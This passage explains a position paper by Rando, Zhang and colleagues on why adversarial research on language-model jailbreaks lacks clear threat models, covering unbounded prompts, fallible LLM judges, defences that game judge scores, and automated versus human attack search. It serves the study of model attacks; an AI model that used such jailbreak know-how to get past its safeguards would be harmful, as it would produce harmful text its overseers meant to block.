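All these limits require an original input, and most also assume a known correct answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that many attacks on language models have neither. Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards.

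An image classifier's correct answer depends on the input, but a harmful response from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt. An attacker seeking one has no original prompt to stay close to, so researchers almost always allow any prompt. Some attackers can also retrain the model, which a limit on inputs doesn't address.

Success is also harder to define. A researcher can check a classifier's output against a label, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the response, and that model can make mistakes or be vulnerable to attack itself. A defence that filters responses much as the judge does may get a nearly perfect score without being safe. Counting every prompt that leads to harmful text as a successful attack is also too broad, because it would include a request to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied.

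The search for attacks is also less systematic. Gradient methods work poorly because prompts are made of discrete symbols and no simple loss measures harm. Rando and colleagues wrote that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Tests are also hard to repeat because companies may change their models without notice. Researchers have not solved even the norm-limited problem after a decade of work, so Rando and colleagues doubt that another decade on these harder problems will bring meaningful progress.

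Their argument applies less to language models with a specific task. In the study of robots that follow written instructions, each attack started from an original instruction with a correct outcome, so an edit limit made sense. However, the researchers also had to ban words that named the attacker's target.
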